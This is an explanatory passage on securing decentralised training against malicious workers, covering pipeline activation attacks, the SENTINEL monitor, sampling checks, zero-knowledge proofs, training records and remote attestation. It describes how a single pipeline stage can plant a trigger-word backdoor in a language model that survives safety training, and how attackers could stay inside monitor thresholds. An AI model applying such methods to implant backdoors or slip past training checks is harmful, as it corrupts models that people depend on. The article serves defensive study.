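Whether a filter is worth using depends on the workers. An open system with thousands of phones is likely to include some malicious ones, and losing a few honest updates matters little. For ten hospitals that know each other and treat very different patients, a strict filter may do more harm than the attack it guards against. Clipping with a generous limit is safer there, since it shrinks extreme updates and leaves most honest ones unchanged.

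All of these filters except clipping need several versions of the same quantity to compare. A phone that receives one broadcast model from the root has no second copy to check it against. The same is true in pipeline-parallel training, where each worker usually gets its input from a single predecessor.

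## What changes when workers pass intermediate results to one another?

In pipeline-parallel training, each worker holds a few consecutive layers of the model, called a stage. Such runs now also happen outside data centres, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls pipeline training over slow internet connections "now well established". Pluralis, a company that builds software for it, trained a model with 7.5 billion weights on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards in a system that anyone could join. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, a run with 13 billion weights followed in September 2026.

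### One batch through four stages

Suppose workers 1 to 4 hold the weights 2, 3, 0.5 and 1, and each multiplies whatever it receives by its weight. Worker 1 receives the input 1 and sends 2 to worker 2, which sends 6 to worker 3, which sends 3 to worker 4, which outputs 3. The intermediate results passed between workers are called activations.

The right answer is 2, but the output is 3. If the system measures the error as half the squared difference, the error changes with the output at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1. Worker 4 multiplies this rate by the activation it received, 1 × 3 = 3, to get the gradient for its own weight. It also multiplies the rate by its weight, 1 × 1 = 1, and sends the result back to worker 3. Worker 3 does the same with the 1 it received, and so on down to worker 1.

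Now suppose someone on the channel between workers 2 and 3 changes the 6 to −6. Worker 3 sends −3, and the final output is −3, which is 5 too low.

| Worker | Weight | Sends forward | Sends back | Gradient for its weight | The same gradient after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 1.5 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1 | −5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 (the output) | 1 | 3 | 15 |

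One false activation has corrupted all four gradients, including those of workers 1 and 2, which had already finished their forward calculations. They should lower their weights but will now raise them. A false gradient sent during the backward pass does less damage because it reaches only the earlier workers.

### Why averaging filters do not apply

Filters such as the trimmed mean fail here because of a "lack of comparable values", as Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) put it in *Position*, an early statement of the problem. They note that most people who start such a run can afford only one pipeline.

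Adding pipelines is of limited help because the copies of worker 2 process different examples, so their activations differ even when all the copies are honest. An activation of −6 that is wrong for one example might be correct for another.

The copies of a stage average the gradients for their weights, and a filter can work at that step. But one false activation spoils the weight gradients of every worker in its pipeline. With eight pipelines of 16 stages, one attacker in each pipeline, or 6 percent of the 128 workers, could leave no correct gradients to average at any stage.

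### An early attack and a way to detect it

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on pipelines of six machines. They trusted the first and last workers, which handle the training text and the answers, and made one worker between them malicious. That worker either reversed the signs of its activations (the forward attack) or sent random numbers instead of gradients (the backward attack). They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

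When the probability of tampering was 70 percent, perplexity rose by a factor of 8 to 87 in 11 of 12 tests. Under the forward attack, the perplexity of a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights rose from 53 to 3,226 on web text. At 30 percent the results were erratic, and the attacked model did better than the clean one in 7 of 12 tests. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted after too much training, which would make them a poor baseline. But overfitting hardly explains perplexities in the thousands.

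To detect tampering, each worker also keeps a copy of the previous worker's layers. In the example, worker 3 would receive worker 2's input and output, multiply 2 by 3, and reject the −6. Worker 2 could also lie about its input by claiming it received −2, so worker 1 sends its output directly to worker 3 as well.

An alert from worker 3 can mean that worker 2 sent a false result, that worker 3 raised a false alarm, or that worker 1 sent the two of them different values. Lu and colleagues rule out the third possibility by routing all messages through a trusted server. Since either worker 2 or worker 3 could still be at fault, the server skips both for that batch and passes worker 1's output straight to worker 4.

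Lu and colleagues report a detection rate of 100 percent, but they derive it by logic and assume a single attacker. If workers 2 and 3 cooperate, worker 3 raises no alarm, and worker 4 finds that worker 3 processed the −6 correctly. A malicious worker can also raise false alarms so that the server skips an honest neighbour.

### A backdoor from a single stage

Reversed signs damage a model so much that anyone who monitors its error will notice. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious worker that leaves the model's ordinary performance intact. Post-training is further training of an existing model, here on conversations about finance. The model had a billion weights split into four stages. The attacker held the second stage, so it saw neither the input text nor the output text.

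The model responded safely to 80 percent of dangerous requests after post-training without an attack, but after the attack it responded safely to only 6 percent of those that contained a secret trigger word. Further safety training did not remove the backdoor, which still worked in about 60 percent of cases. The model's error on the finance data hardly changed, so its owner would have seen nothing wrong.

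The study covers only one small model, and the attacker had to know the original model and which layers it would hold. Knowing the original model is easy, since people who train with strangers usually start from a public one.

*Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, where the two lead researchers work, warns that checks based on how well a model learns may give no security against this attack. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes such a check, which judges each worker by how training changes when the system removes or replaces that worker. A worker whose backdoor leaves the error unchanged would probably pass. Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work.

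### How SENTINEL monitors a pipeline

Lu's scheme makes workers repeat every calculation, which halves the speed of training by the estimate of Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*. Their own method, which Pluralis published in March 2026, compares each message with what is normal for its stage. It needs several workers per stage, fewer than half of them malicious. Trusted machines called verifiers relay all messages between stages and work as follows:

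1. For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average m of the activations. In step t, it calculates mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1hₜ, where hₜ is the mean of what the stage's workers sent. If the old average was 1 and the workers' mean is 1.2, the new average is 1.02. The verifier does the same for gradients, with 0.8 and 0.2.
2. It measures how far each worker's message is from the previous average. It does this in four ways, such as the mean absolute difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.
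3. It compares each distance D with those it accepted over the past 100 steps. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are their lower quartile, median and upper quartile, it flags the worker when |D − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁).

With quartiles of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and k = 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.4 and 1.6. It keeps adjusting k so that only a small share of normal messages, such as 1 percent, falls outside this range.

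The running average describes a stage's typical output rather than the correct output for a particular batch, so SENTINEL can detect implausible messages but not wrong ones that look plausible. The average has to include earlier steps, because when Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the current step's mean, 77 percent of the workers they banned were honest.

The verifier bans a flagged worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is about 100 times the threshold. A hundred clean steps in a row cancel one violation. The verifier also alerts the other verifiers to the affected batch, so that they don't flag honest workers who processed a false activation. During the backward pass, verifiers replace the affected gradients with the running average, which lets training continue without alerting the attacker. If more than half of a stage's workers look abnormal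 at once, the verifier treats this as a change in the data and drops the flags.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes a fixed threshold τ. Let γ be the malicious share of a stage's workers, L a limit on how strongly the distance reacts to a change in a message, and G a limit on how much the layers amplify that change. According to Dolatabadi and colleagues, an undetected attacker can change a message by at most

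ε = τ / (L(1 + γ))

This changes the stage's weight gradient by at most ζ = γGε. After T steps of training,

average squared gradient ≤ A/T + Bζ² + Cσ²

where σ² measures the ordinary randomness of training and A, B and C are constants. The first term disappears as training continues and the second does not, so training approaches a point where the gradient is small but not necessarily zero. A stricter threshold brings it closer.

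The proof shows only that changes of at most ε escape detection, but its conclusion requires that the verifier catch every larger change. The bound may also be very loose, because G multiplies the sensitivities of all later stages. If ten later stages can each double a change, they contribute a factor of 1,024 to G.

Even a sound version would not show what the model has learned. A model with a backdoor can also have a small gradient, and Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude backdoors from their claims.

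### Detection scores

The main tests used a language model with 0.6 billion weights, split into 16 stages with eight simulated workers each. Every stage open to attack had two malicious workers, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. Without an attack, the model's loss after 5,000 steps was 3.82. The table shows selected results on web text.

| Attack | Attackers caught | Banned workers who were malicious | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
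|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced by zeros | 100% | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 89% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 92% | 85% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients replaced by plausible noise | 79% | 100% | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

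SENTINEL stopped every attack that would have wrecked the model, usually within about seven steps. It missed reversed gradients, probably because gradients average close to zero, so a value and its negative are about equally far from the average. This failure illustrates the gap in the proof, since reversing a gradient changes it by twice its length.

Dolatabadi and colleagues understate the effect of undetected attackers when they call it negligible. One undetected attack reversed a random 1 percent of the gradients' signs and raised the loss to 3.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 54 instead of 46.

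In a harder test, three of the eight workers in each stage used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL caught 87 to 92 percent of these attackers, and the final loss stayed within about 0.01 of a run without attackers. On the largest model, which had 4 billion weights and was trained by 176 workers, SENTINEL caught only 69 percent of the attackers, but 95 percent of the workers it banned were malicious, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

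The most realistic test ran on 128 separate cloud machines for 2,500 steps. Under a mixture of activation and gradient attacks, SENTINEL caught two-thirds of the attackers and banned no honest workers. Training continued normally, while the same attacks disrupted an unprotected run.

### When honest workers get banned

SENTINEL's false positives were worst in a model with 1.2 billion weights when attackers sent old activations. It caught every attacker, but only 37.5 percent of the workers it banned were malicious. Banning everyone in the attacked stages would have given the same score, since the same percentage of those workers were malicious. Honest workers also suffered when more than about 60 percent of the attackers acted together.

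Mistakes can spread further in SWARM, the system that Dolatabadi and colleagues used for the cloud test. SWARM sends each batch to whichever worker is available, so an undetected attacker eventually works with every verifier. The attacker can corrupt all the verifiers' running averages until they flag the honest workers in the attacker's stage.

The method also depends on an honest majority in every stage, which is hard to ensure with only eight workers in each. If every worker has a 25 percent chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one of 16 stages has four or more attackers is about 85 percent. The experiments avoided this by spreading the attackers evenly. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many attackers a system can tolerate if it assigns workers at random:

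b = dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/e))

Here p is the number of stages, d is the number of workers in each stage, and e is the accepted risk that at least one stage lacks an honest majority. For 16 stages of eight workers and a risk of 5 percent, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. With 100 workers per stage and the same risk, it allows up to 528 attackers among the 1,600 workers.

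### Trusted machines and an honest start

SWARM already has machines that relay every message, and the organiser normally runs them. Adding SENTINEL to these relays is cheap. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a relay costs 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker when the model has 4 billion weights.

However, the relays bring back a central party that everyone has to trust. Someone who took over a verifier could alter any message passing through it or have honest workers banned. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave volunteer-run verifiers to future work. They also assume that honest workers hold the first layer and the last two, because an attacker there could corrupt the input or the error measurement directly.

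SENTINEL also needs a warm-up with only honest workers to learn what normal messages look like. In the main tests, this took the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, and ending it sooner led to more false accusations. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the organiser of a 40-stage run could begin with 40 machines of its own and later admit 280 public ones. This is reasonable for a company with enough hardware to hold the whole model, but it rules out volunteers who pool their computers because none of them has that much hardware.

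### Attackers who drift slowly

An attacker who knows the method can try to move the running average a little at a time. Suppose honest workers send 1, and two of a stage's eight workers always send the current average plus 0.6, the most the verifier accepts. The average m then settles where

m = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25(m + 0.6)

which gives m = 1.2. The honest workers prevent it from rising any further. But SENTINEL recalculates its limits from recently accepted messages, which include the attackers', so the permitted distance may grow too.

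Dolatabadi and colleagues tested attackers who kept their own running average and pushed their messages towards a chosen target. SENTINEL detected all of them, and the loss stayed at about 3.8. Without protection the loss reached 7.8, so the attack was severe. They do not report results for weaker versions, so it is unclear how much damage an attacker could do by staying just inside SENTINEL's limits for thousands of steps.

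### Which attacks would signatures stop?

Signatures, or the authentication codes in mutual TLS, would stop the attack in the four-stage example, because worker 3 would reject the altered 6. To prevent replays, each message also has to identify its step, batch and direction. This protection matters even with SENTINEL in place, because an attacker on an unprotected channel could alter an honest worker's messages five times and get that worker banned.

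Signatures would not stop any of the attacks that Lu, Dolatabadi and their colleagues tested, because all of them came from workers with valid keys. Those workers could also label old activations with the current step number. However, signatures would make some lies easier to prove. If worker 1 sent different values to workers 2 and 3 in Lu's scheme, they could prove it by comparing the two signed messages.

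Signatures also conflict with one part of SENTINEL. When a verifier replaces a gradient with the running average, the next worker has to accept the verifier's signature in place of the original worker's, just as the recipient of a sum from an intermediate aggregator has to accept the aggregator's signature.

Signatures cannot detect the backdoor attack of Ersoy and colleagues, because the attacking worker tampers with the layers it holds. The activations it sends are the genuine outputs of those layers, and it signs them correctly. Detecting the attack would require checking how the worker changed its weights.

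## How can a root check that an authenticated worker did its work correctly?

A valid signature shows which worker sent an update, but not that the update is right. Even an honest worker will sign a wrong number if its processor is faulty. SENTINEL misses false results that look plausible, so catching those requires checking the work itself. The root can have some of the calculations repeated, ask the worker for a proof or a record of them, or rely on hardware in the worker's machine to report which program the machine ran.

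### Honest workers with faulty hardware

Processors sometimes return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 such incidents, traced to 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours of language model training at ByteDance. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure.

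At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Other companies' figures are similar. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated one incident every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, and Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.

None of the errors that Lei and colleagues reproduced arose in communication, perhaps because network links have several layers of error checks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and found that wrong values were rare but could be off by large factors.

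Testing GPUs in advance misses many of these faults. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (*SDCs in the Wild*, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and report that standard tests miss more than 60 percent of such GPUs. When they repeated the calculations that had exposed the faults, the failure rate ranged from 100 percent to about one in 100 million attempts. About 40 percent of the faults appeared only after roughly a year of use.

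Checks during training work better. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and calculate them again for the backward pass. Lei and colleagues compare the two versions, which should be identical, and add checksums for some other calculations. Their system slowed training by 0.86 percent. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats only the part of each step where errors do the most lasting damage and monitors the rest, which slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 percent on models with 0.6 and 1 billion weights.

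These checks run on the worker's own machine. They help an honest operator find a broken GPU, but a malicious worker can turn them off or falsify their results.

### Repeating a random sample of steps

The root could repeat a worker's entire calculation, but then it would not need the worker. It can instead repeat a random sample. Suppose the root checks each training step with probability q, independently of the others, and the worker falsifies k steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − q, so all k escape with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The root therefore catches at least one with probability

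P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| False steps | Root checks 1% of steps | Root checks 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.997% |
| 300 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes that the worker cannot predict which steps the root will check. The worker should therefore send a signed hash of each result before the root chooses the steps. Otherwise, the worker could do the chosen steps honestly and cheat on the others. The formula also assumes that the root recognises every false result it checks. If it recognises only half of them, q is effectively halved.

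Sampling works well against cheating that continues over many steps, but poorly against a single false step. To catch one false step with 95 percent probability, the root would have to repeat 95 percent of the training. Under plain averaging, a single update can replace the whole model, so the root also needs to limit how much damage one step can do.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combine the two for a group of workers without a root:

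1. A public random number determines which examples each worker uses, so anyone can repeat its calculation.
2. Each worker publishes a signed hash of its gradient.
3. The workers combine their gradients with a clipping rule, which limits the effect of any one of them.
4. They jointly draw a new random number that no worker can predict or control. It picks one or more validators, and a worker for each validator to check.
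5. Each validator repeats the chosen worker's calculation, instead of computing its own next gradient, and compares the result with the published hash.

A malicious validator could accuse an honest worker, so when a validator makes an accusation, all the others repeat the disputed calculation and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps, and the model regained its earlier accuracy. One validator per step was enough against every attack except *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators (an eighth of the group's computing power).

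A rough calculation shows why the bans came so quickly. With one validator, the chance that an honest worker checks an attacker in the first step is 9/16 × 7/15, or about 26 percent. The chance falls as attackers are banned, but the expected waits to find all seven add up to only about 37 steps.

The method also detects false training data, because the random number determines which examples each worker trains on. A worker that trains on wrong labels gets a different gradient from the validator's. But every worker needs access to all the training data, which rules the method out for most federated learning.

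### Checking calculations on secret data

Secure multi-party computation lets several servers train a model together without sharing the data openly. Each server holds only some pieces of each number and cannot read the number from them. The more efficient protocols assume that every server follows the rules. In many of them, a dishonest server can add an error of its choice to the result of any multiplication, even though it cannot see the numbers being multiplied.

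*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows how such errors can plant backdoors in small models. The backdoors worked almost every time, and the models' ordinary accuracy fell by at most about four points, so checking accuracy would not reliably reveal the attack.

An attack on a model that classifies pictures of clothing altered about 1.5 million multiplications. By the sampling formula, checking 2 in 100,000 multiplications would miss every altered one with a probability of about one in ten trillion. However, Jagielski and colleagues do not know how to build such a check. The servers must not learn in advance which multiplications it will cover, and the obvious ways of hiding this add as much overhead as protecting every multiplication.

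They also expect that an attacker could succeed with far fewer changes. If 1,500 altered multiplications were enough, the same check would catch the attack only 3 percent of the time. Protocols that protect every multiplication already exist and would stop these attacks, but they are slower.

### Why two honest results can differ

Comparing hashes works only if two honest machines get exactly the same numbers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and between GPU models. A hash changes completely even if only the last digit differs, so an honest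 worker could appear to be cheating.

One solution is to make training repeatable, which Zheng and colleagues did by fixing the random numbers, the GPU's calculation methods and the order of communication. They could then give two halves of a cluster the same examples and look for the first difference in their results. Fixing the order changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent. But they used ByteDance's own cluster, whereas volunteers may bring many kinds of GPU that round differently.

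The other solution is to accept small differences, but then a malicious worker can make small changes too. Low-precision numbers make this worse. Lei and colleagues show the effect with a checksum for matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. Suppose a worker multiplies two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where semicolons separate the rows. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by the column (11, 15) gives 41 and 93, which are also the sums of the rows of AB. If a fault changes the 22 to 25, the first row adds up to 44 and the check fails. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes over a thousand times fewer multiplications than repeating the product.

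When the checksums were in a common 16-bit format instead of 32-bit, an error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to catch it as reliably, because rounding hid the smaller errors.

A malicious worker could also change 19 and 22 to 20 and 21, which leaves the sum at 41. The root can detect this by weighting the columns with random numbers that it reveals only after the worker has committed to its result. With weights of 2 and 5, the true row gives 19 × 2 + 22 × 5 = 148, but the false one gives 145. The root still needs both original matrices, so the check saves computation but does not keep the data private.

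### How INTELLECT-2 checked outside workers

Open networks can make checking easier by giving outsiders only work that takes little compute to verify. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers contributed by others, took this approach with INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights released in May 2025. The company trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers to problems and training makes the successful ones more likely. Outside workers generated the answers, while trusted machines calculated the gradients, so no outsider could send a false gradient.

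A worker could still save money by using a smaller model, or send answers that the real model never produced. To catch this, each worker had to attach a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results. A trusted validator ran the finished answer through the model and compared fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking an answer is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the answer's words at once instead of one after another. A fixed formula assigned the problems, so workers could not choose only the ones that suited them.

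*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such fingerprints as a statistical check that takes little compute and makes cheating unlikely to succeed, but doesn't rule it out. The method also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary federated learning, where the worker's main job is to calculate an update from data that the root cannot see.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

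Zero-knowledge proofs of training use commitments as *Armadillo* does, but they cover a whole calculation instead of only the size of an update. The worker commits to its data, weights and intermediate results, expresses the calculation as a set of equations, and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy them.

Many of these proofs use sumcheck, a method that verifies a long sum with a few random questions. Suppose a worker claims that the values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy add up to 11 over the four combinations where x and y are each 0 or 1.

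1. The worker adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 2 + 7x. The root checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
2. The root picks a random number, 5, and calculates g(5) = 37. The worker now has to prove that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 37. It sends h(y) = 11 + 15y, and the root checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
3. The root picks another random number, 2, and checks that h(2) and f(5, 2) are both 41.

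If the worker had claimed a total of 12, it would have needed a false g, such as 3 + 6x, to pass step 1. This equals the true g, 2 + 7x, only when x is 1. If the root chooses any other x, the worker must prove another false claim. In real systems, the root chooses x from so many numbers that the worker has almost no chance of escaping detection.

A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Each number in a matrix product is a sum, so the method suits neural networks. The commitments let the root check the last value without seeing the data. The proofs use whole numbers, which avoids disagreements over rounding, but the worker has to convert the model to them first.

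The root can usually check a proof within seconds, but producing it is slow. The table shows four systems. Most of the figures come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, but *zkLLMPoT* (2026) provides the one for Kaizen, an earlier system. The researchers used different hardware and settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Largest model listed | Time to produce the proof |
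|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | The worker carried out each training step correctly | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | The worker carried out each fine-tuning step correctly | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes per step |
| VeriDP | The worker limited each example's gradient and added the promised privacy noise | 11.2 million weights | 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per example |
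| zkLLMPoT | The finished model performs as claimed on inputs an auditor chooses | 13 billion weights | About 2 minutes per test of 512 tokens |

VeriLoRA handles large models partly because it covers low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving a training step still takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. At the slowest reported speed, 10,000 steps would take about 42 minutes to run and 29 days to prove.

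zkLLMPoT avoids this problem by checking only the result, so its cost does not grow with the length of training. But it says much less about how the worker trained the model. A model with a backdoor could pass unless the auditor happened to choose an input containing the trigger. The two-minute figure also covers only some of the model's operations.

A proof for every step can show that the worker used the data it committed to, but not that the data are accurate. For example, a worker could commit to mislabelled pictures, train on them correctly and produce a valid proof.

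### A signed record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that is much faster than a full cryptographic proof because it replaces most of the proof with a record and random checks. Liu and Sharma designed it so researchers could prove which data they had used to train a model, but a root could ask a worker for the same evidence.

A recording program runs beside the training program on the worker's machine. For each step, it records a hash of the examples and fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state (running averages and other values carried from one step to the next). It signs each record and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or change a record without breaking the chain. After recording the result of a step, it decides at random whether to repeat that step. Liu and Sharma repeated 1 percent of steps. Because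 the recording program repeats steps on the same hardware, rounding differences are not a problem.

The system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use 1.11 times as much memory on the largest model tested, which had 2.02 billion weights. In tests where workers secretly added, removed or replaced text, it detected nearly every attack large enough to poison a model. It can also show whether a particular passage was in the training data, if the wording matches exactly.

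The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. When the program repeats a step, it compares the complete optimiser state, but only a fingerprint of the weights and one weight chosen at random. Suppose the fingerprint records 20 independent combinations of the numbers in each row of weights. An attacker can then alter as few as 21 numbers in the same row without changing the fingerprint. In a model with 100 million weights, the random check has a 21 in 100 million chance of hitting one of them. Since the program repeats only 1 percent of steps, the guaranteed chance of catching this false step is about one in 500 million.

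Such a small change might not help the attacker much. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model's behaviour while preserving its fingerprint, and the fingerprint revealed every attempt they report. But other attackers may find better methods, which the proof does not rule out.

The system also allows only one attempt per run, so that a worker cannot keep restarting training until the random checks miss its false steps. Liu and Sharma say that cheating by restarting would take 100 full runs on average. By the sampling formula, however, a worker with 300 false steps escapes detection about once in 20 runs, and one with a single false step usually escapes on the first try. The protection therefore depends on enforcing the one-attempt limit.

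The recording program is the weakest point, because it runs on a machine that the worker controls. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code to make it hard to understand or modify, and they assume that the worker cannot forge its behaviour. They gave the software to an AI agent, Kimi K3, which tried for eight hours to produce a false record that would pass, and failed. This is weak evidence of security, and they acknowledge that they did not conduct a full professional audit. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the scrambled code, but would require more computation.

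### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on hardware to protect the evidence from the machine's owner. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the processor a private key that software cannot read, and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the worker loads the training program, the processor calculates a hash of it.
3. The root sends the worker a random number, called a challenge.
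4. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the challenge.
5. The root checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signature and the challenge, and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

The challenge prevents a worker from reusing an old report. However, the hash shows only which program the machine loaded, and an attacker may exploit a bug to make an approved program do something else while it runs.

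*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* proposes recording what the worker's program does. A recorder in the protected part of the processor logs the order in which the program's parts run and any changes to important values, such as the weights and gradients. The processor signs a hash of this log together with the update and the challenge. The root accepts the update only if the log matches the expected course of training.

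The tests used 100 workers and two datasets of small images. Some workers switched to a malicious training method or replaced their honest updates with false ones, aiming to make the model misclassify images that contained a trigger. These attacks never succeeded with attestation, but without it they succeeded in up to 99.9 percent of cases when the root used Krum. On Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training 8.7 to 20 percent slower, and the root could check a report in less than 7 milliseconds.

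The perfect score is limited evidence about other attacks, because the attacks tested broke exactly the rules that the recorder enforces. The recorder prevents the program from changing its data after loading them, but it cannot detect pictures that were mislabelled beforehand. Attestation also doesn't detect silent data corruption, since a faulty GPU can run the approved program and still produce a wrong result.

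### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The scheme is not claimed to withstand an attacker with physical access to the worker. Three attacks published in October 2025 showed how serious this limitation can be. Protected areas in server processors encrypt the data they store in ordinary memory chips. In the attacked systems, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repetitions.

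Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University exploited this in an attack called WireTap. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a device between the processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic, and worked out the key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestation reports. A related attack, TEE.fail, did the same on newer servers with DDR5 memory. It also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, so a machine could appear to be running an AI program under protection when it was not.

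Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and other universities, used a device that cost about $50. The device behaved normally when the computer started and later redirected memory accesses, which let the attackers read or replace protected data on Intel and AMD systems.

A worker with a stolen attestation key can sign a report stating that it ran the approved program, even if it ran a different one. The root will accept such reports until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key.

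Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protection. This is reasonable if a worker runs in a large data centre whose staff have no motive to attack it, but not well suited to an open network, where the person the root distrusts often owns the computer and can take as long as necessary to open it.

### Which method suits which worker?

| Method | What the root must trust | Extra cost | Does it catch false training data? |
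|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a sample, as in Gorbunov's tests | An honest majority of workers | Up to one-eighth of the computing power | Yes, if the system assigns the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | The cryptography and the equations that describe the training | About 1,000 times the step's own running time for low-rank fine-tuning | Only if the data differ from what the worker committed to |
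| Training Witnesses | A scrambled program on the worker's machine | Up to 19% more time | It finds undeclared or missing data, but not false labels |
| Remote attestation with a recorder | The manufacturer, the recorder and everyone with physical access | 9% to 20% more time | Only if someone changes the data after loading |

Repeating a sample of the work is the best choice when the training data are public, because it needs no special hardware and also catches honest mistakes. It is less useful against rare hardware faults, which may affect only one step. The operator's own checks during training take less computation and cover far more calculations, so they suit those faults better.

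When workers have private data, the choice of method depends on how much the root trusts them. Ten hospitals that mainly fear hackers could use attestation, since an attacker who breaks in over the internet cannot attach a device to the memory. A root that suspects the hospitals themselves needs zero-knowledge proofs, the only method here that neither reveals the data nor requires trusting the worker's machine.

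The proofs would take less computation if the root asked for them on only a random sample of steps. Suppose a worker commits to every step and then has to prove 1 percent of them. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as a step, the total work is about 11 times that of ordinary training instead of 1,001 times. If 300 steps were false, the root would still have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. The worker would have to store the weights and data for each step until it learned which steps the root had chosen.

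The root cannot use any of these methods to check whether a private record is true. If a hospital labels tumours as harmless and then trains on those labels exactly as instructed, its proofs and attestation reports will be valid. Someone with access to the scans would have to re-examine a sample of scans to find the false labels.
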